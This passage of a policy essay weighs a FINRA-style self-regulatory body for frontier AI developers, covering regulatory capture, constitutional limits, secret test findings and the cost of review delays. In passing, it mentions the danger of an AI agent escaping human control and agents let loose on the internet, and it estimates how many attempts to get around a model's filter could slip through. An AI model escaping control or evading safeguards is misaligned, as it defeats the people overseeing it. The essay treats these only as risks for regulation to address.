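Critics of an AI SRO worry about capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, because developers would supply most of the SRO's money and expertise. Gondwe adds that Google wants its organization to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which would make it easier to portray a cautious decision as unpatriotic. He calls for a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies.

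The small number of developers makes capture more likely in one way. If FINRA's members shared its budget equally, each would pay about

$1.3 billion / 3,200 ≈ $406,000

or 0.03 percent. (Large firms actually pay far more than small ones.) An AI body with 12 members would get more than 8 percent of its money from each. A dispute with one member over fees would matter much more to it.

Thomas's charge on computing power would spread the cost among everyone who rents it. But Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power, so two of the regulated companies would still collect much of the money. A charge fixed by statute would help more, because the companies could not cut the body's budget after a harsh decision.

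Board seats are harder to protect. Thomas wants independent governors whom industry respects, so he would require a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors to approve each new independent governor. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate. Over several years, they could keep out the toughest critics without winning a vote on a rule. The supervising agency could fill those seats instead, but that would give the president more influence over the board.

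A small membership is also easier to oversee. An agency, journalists and Congress can watch a dozen AI developers closely, whereas a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers. Thomas also expects developers to want strict scrutiny of their rivals. That seems right when a rule would cost one company more than another, but less so when a weak rule would save all of them money.

Established companies might also write rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas considers this a smaller danger than in finance, because anyone who can spend billions of dollars training a model can afford to comply with safety rules. But a rule that required two years of incident records would exclude even a well-funded startup in its first year. He would let newcomers object during public comment, and would have the agency set the membership threshold and the rules for open-weight models, so that developers of closed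 models could not write rules for their open-weight competitors.

### What FINRA's record shows

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is a clear example of capture. In 1994, economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which the association then ran, almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. A dealer might buy at $10 and sell at $10.25, but would avoid $10.125. Narrowing that gap by 12.5 cents would have saved investors $125 on 1,000 shares. The SEC later found that the association had failed to police the dealers properly, and it required changes that gave the public more seats on the association's board.

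More recent complaints concern weak enforcement. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply, according to Kahn. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that it had not applied the label to any firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

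Investors' lawyers have an interest in stricter rules, but even they don't want to abolish FINRA. PIABA's *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA’s Systematic Problems* (2026) says FINRA has good rules and is worth fixing, but accuses it of neglecting investor protection for decades. Investor advocates warned of an "industry-first" attitude at a House hearing in March 2026, according to Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra’s Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026).

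Conservatives have often complained instead that FINRA has too much power. Burton (2017), in *Reforming FINRA*, argued that it was largely unaccountable to both the industry and the public and did not give people the protections they normally have against a government regulator. Representative Ann Wagner, a Republican, criticized it as both too powerful and too timid, as InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023) reported. Both criticisms can be true if a regulator treats small firms harshly and large ones gently.

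The record is a good reason to distrust an SRO that nobody supervises. It is weaker evidence that an agency working alone would do better, because there is no stock market where the SEC inspected every broker itself to compare with. The SEC also failed to catch Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud, despite repeated warnings over many years. Thomas argues that an AI body could learn from such scandals. For example, it could have a whistleblower office from the start, whereas FINRA created its own only after the Madoff fraud.

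### What law would it enforce?

A broker who lies to a customer breaks federal law whether or not FINRA has a rule about it. FINRA enforces that law as well as its own rules, and Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities statutes and SEC oversight. Federal law imposes no comparable set of duties on frontier developers. If an AI SRO had no rule against letting agents loose on the internet, it might have no law or rule to enforce against a developer that did so.

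Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a similar lesson in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026). He thinks SROs could be part of AI regulation but should never be all of it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, is more skeptical. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its experts as finding "little evidence" that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even under SEC supervision. The group expects an AI body with no agency supervising it to be even weaker.

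That expectation is reasonable. If a voluntary body finds a developer's filter inadequate, the developer can resign and release the model anyway, whereas a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA has to stop trading. No agency can take over a case that the body's managers would rather not fight, or write a rule that its members don't want. Careful members might also hesitate to agree on strict standards for fear of an antitrust suit. Even the nuclear industry's voluntary body had a federal regulator behind it.

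Congress could supply the missing underlying law in the same statute that created the SRO. The statute could require developers to keep catastrophic risk low, protect their models' weights and report serious incidents. The SRO would then fill in the technical details. If it later failed, those duties would remain and the agency could enforce them itself.

### How much power can a private body have?

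Under a US constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private organization help regulate people who haven't agreed to its authority only if public officials keep control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a system in which coal producers proposed prices but a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

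Whether a supervised industry body is constitutional can depend on the powers of its government supervisor. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to write national safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules only if they were inconsistent with the statute and could not change them on its own. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules. Appeals courts later disagreed about whether the authority's enforcement powers were also unconstitutional.

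FINRA has also had legal trouble over enforcement. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI SRO that kept a model off the market would raise the same issue, since its decision could cost the developer billions of dollars before any government official had reviewed it.

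The Cato Institute argues that a self-regulatory organization is attractive because it can act faster than an agency, but that the more power it has, the more approvals and appeals the Constitution requires. In finance, William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve and hoped never to use it. By 1975, experience had exposed enough gaps that Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry's rules and discipline. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas likewise finds the argument for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

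To ease the problem, Cato proposes several smaller bodies. A cybersecurity group might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency and a biology group to the health department, and the government would have to promptly review any decision to block a model. Specialists might well write better tests. But a frontier model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer would need approval from several bodies, and no existing department is responsible for the danger that an agent escapes human control.

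Thomas writes that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He considers this a reason to prefer an SRO, whose governors the president could not dismiss. But courts allow private rules largely because an agency controls them, and the president now controls the agency. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could change the SRO's rules, require the agency to give reasons and let courts review disputes. Those limits would slow political interference, but an SRO fully independent of the president would not satisfy the Constitution.

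### Secret findings and uncertain tests

An SRO with early access to every frontier model would be a valuable target for spies. Unlike a report on a broker's bookkeeping, a report on how a model broke into a power company might be useful to a foreign army. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the SRO would become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies if they controlled its findings, but that if the agencies stayed out, the United States might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

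The rules for who sees which results would be set before the first test. The public would see a rating, the developer would get a confidential report, and officials with security clearance would hold the most dangerous details. This would serve the public better than Google's plan to send audit reports in confidence to the organization it proposes. But citizens would still have to trust a rating without seeing the evidence for it, so someone outside the self-regulatory organization, such as a congressional auditor with clearance, should check a sample of the ratings.

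Testing itself is immature. Nguyen and colleagues point out that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. Suppose a filter stops all of 100 attempts to get around it. If the attempts were independent, a filter that failed 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

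A developer receiving a million such attempts could then let 30,000 through. More tests would narrow the uncertainty, but only for the kinds of attack the testers had tried.

Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret from developers. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's process and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day, and would describe early results as provisional. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining "safe", and would have organizations such as RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, do the evaluations. Developers would have to promise money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

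Immature testing is a reason to make modest claims, but it doesn't favor self-governance over an SRO, because developers rely on the same tests when they decide for themselves. An SRO would at least let one group of testers compare every developer's models under the same conditions.

### Is a national regulator a mistake?

Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that Zuckerberg, who fears that even a month's delay could help China, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Sacks made a similar complaint in July when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones. Claims Journal reported that he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

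The delay from a review could matter. If the best open-weight models still trail the frontier by about three months, a 30-day review would use up a third of that lead. Under Hassabis's plan, a Chinese developer would need the same approval to sell in the United States, but it could release its model everywhere else without waiting.

But a review need not delay a release by a full month. Hassabis proposes up to 30 days, during which a developer could finish its own tests and prepare the launch. Delays also happen without a regulator, as when the June order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days. A company worried about delay might reasonably prefer a predictable month of review before release to a sudden order afterwards.

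Zuckerberg's objection is strongest against a rule that makes every frontier model wait, however small the improvement. An SRO could exempt minor updates and save the full review for models with substantially new abilities, much as FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once while major ones wait for approval. Someone would still have to decide which updates were minor, and if developers decided for themselves, they could avoid the review by calling a major release a minor update.
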